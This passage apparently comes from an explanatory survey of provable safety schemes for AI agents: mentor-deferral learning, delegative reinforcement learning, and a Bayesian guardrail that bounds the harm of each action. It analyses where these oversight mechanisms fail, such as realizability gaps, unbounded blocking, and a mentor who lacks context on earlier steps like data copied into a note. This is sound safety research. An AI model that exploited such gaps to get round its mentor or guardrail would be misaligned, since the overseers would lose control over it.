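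The results of their simulation were much better than these bounds guarantee. A travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients, who leave if the recommendations stop matching their tastes, and the imitator chooses among about half a million models of the travel agent's behaviour. Over 20 simulations of 32,768 rounds each, the imitator asked the mentor 487 times on average and lost no client. Clients wanted a recommendation in about 12,300 rounds per simulation, so it asked in about 4% of those. The simulated mentor exactly matched one of the imitator's models, which no human mentor would do.

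### A mentor who only has to be safe

Vanessa Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also relies on a prior, but requires less of the mentor. According to Plaut and colleagues, the mentor only has to act safely and have some chance of taking the best action, and the agent can then approach the best possible reward even if the mentor does not. The guarantee covers reward over an infinite run, with later rewards counting for less, and the average loss goes to zero as the agent gives more weight to the distant future. It requires a finite set of hypotheses that includes the truth and a finite number of states, so the agent could eventually ask about every state. The loss bound grows in proportion to the number of states, which is astronomically large for a server.

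### A bound on the harm of each action

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) aims for a guardrail that calculates an upper limit on the probability that a proposed action causes harm, and blocks the action if the limit is too high. Its approach does not involve a mentor. For each theory of the world, the guardrail multiplies the theory's current weight by its predicted probability of harm. It then uses the prediction of the theory with the largest product as the limit.

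| Theory | Weight | Predicted chance of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| B | 9% | 5% | 0.45% |
| C | 1% | 60% | 0.60% |

The weighted average of the predictions is 1.1%, but theory C has the largest product, so the limit is 60% and the guardrail blocks the action. If further observations reduced C's weight to 0.1%, B would have the largest product and the limit would fall to 5%.

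If the true theory has a positive prior weight and the observations are independent draws from one distribution, the limit is valid after enough observations, though nobody knows how many are enough. Bengio and colleagues also derive limits for dependent observations, the case that matters for an agent. Those limits hold at all times with a chosen probability.

The limit applies to single actions, but it can also bound an episode's risk because the probability of harm is conditional on the agent's current situation, however the agent got there. If the guardrail lets through only actions with a valid limit of 0.001%, the risk of a 1,000-step episode is at most 1%, plus the probability that the limits are wrong. The agent's own choices invalidate ordinary calibration but not this sum. However, a single plausible theory that predicts more harm can block an action, and there is no proven limit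 on how many actions the guardrail would block. If the operator sent blocked actions to a mentor, the mentor could have to answer a question at every step.

| Theory | What the bound covers | What the agent needs at the start | Questions to the mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | Total chance of catastrophe in T rounds, relative to the mentor | A known, simple class containing the mentor's policy; no prior | Share goes to zero, very slowly if n is large |
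| Cohen and Hutter | Being the first to cause a given event, over all time | Positive weight on the true environment | Probability goes to zero at an unknown rate |
| Cohen and colleagues | A given event within a fixed number of steps | Positive weight on the mentor's true policy | At most of order T^(2/3), with a huge constant |
| Kosoy | Reward over the whole run | Finite set of hypotheses containing the truth | Finite number of states to ask about |
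| Bengio and colleagues | Harm from each action | Positive weight on the true theory | No mentor, no limit on blocked actions |

### Is the truth among the hypotheses?

All five theories assume that the agent's hypotheses include the truth, an assumption known as realizability. Cohen and Hutter point out that this assumption is harmless if the hypotheses include every world that a computer program could simulate. But nobody can do the Bayesian calculations for such a set, and the two present their agent as an ideal for practical methods to approximate. Cohen and colleagues can make their imitator computable in principle by restricting the hypotheses to fast programs, but they concede that a computational model will never match a real mentor exactly. They also have no general advice on setting α, which depends on the unknown weight of the true policy.

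If none of the hypotheses is true, the weights tend to concentrate on those closest to the truth, as Bengio and colleagues note for independent data. Those hypotheses can still be badly wrong about rare harm. Suppose a command deletes a backup once in 10,000 uses, and the closest hypothesis predicts that it never does. That hypothesis fits almost all the evidence, so its weight stays high even though it underestimates the risk that the guardrail should catch.

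Plaut's approach avoids Bayesian calculations, but its list of candidate policies can be far too long to compute. For one input dimension and a million rounds, the list can contain up to 410,000 policies if the VC dimension is 1, and about $10^{56}$ if it is 10. The algorithm has to update the policies' weights whenever the mentor answers one of its random questions. It also assumes that the agent sees everything relevant about its situation, but an agent on a server may not see that another program is about to delete the second copy of a file.

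### How good the mentor has to be

Plaut's guarantee is relative to a mentor who handles every round, not only the rounds in which the agent asks. A mentor who makes one harmful choice in 1,000 would, as before, fail in 63% of episodes by handling all 1,000 steps. An agent with zero regret could fail just as often, because here it learns its behaviour from the mentor and inherits the mentor's risks. The mentor would need a risk of about one in 200,000 per step to use up only half of the 1% target, compared with one in 4,000 when the agent deferred only 20 steps.

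In one respect, the mentor's task in these theories is easier than answering an approval prompt, because the mentor chooses the action instead of judging the agent's proposal. Cohen and Hutter observe that people may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if they would never carry it out themselves. Having the mentor choose therefore helps with harm that builds up over harmless-looking steps, as long as the mentor knows what has happened so far. A mentor who answers one question at step 800, without knowing that the agent copied a customer's data into a note at step 400, may well choose to send the note.
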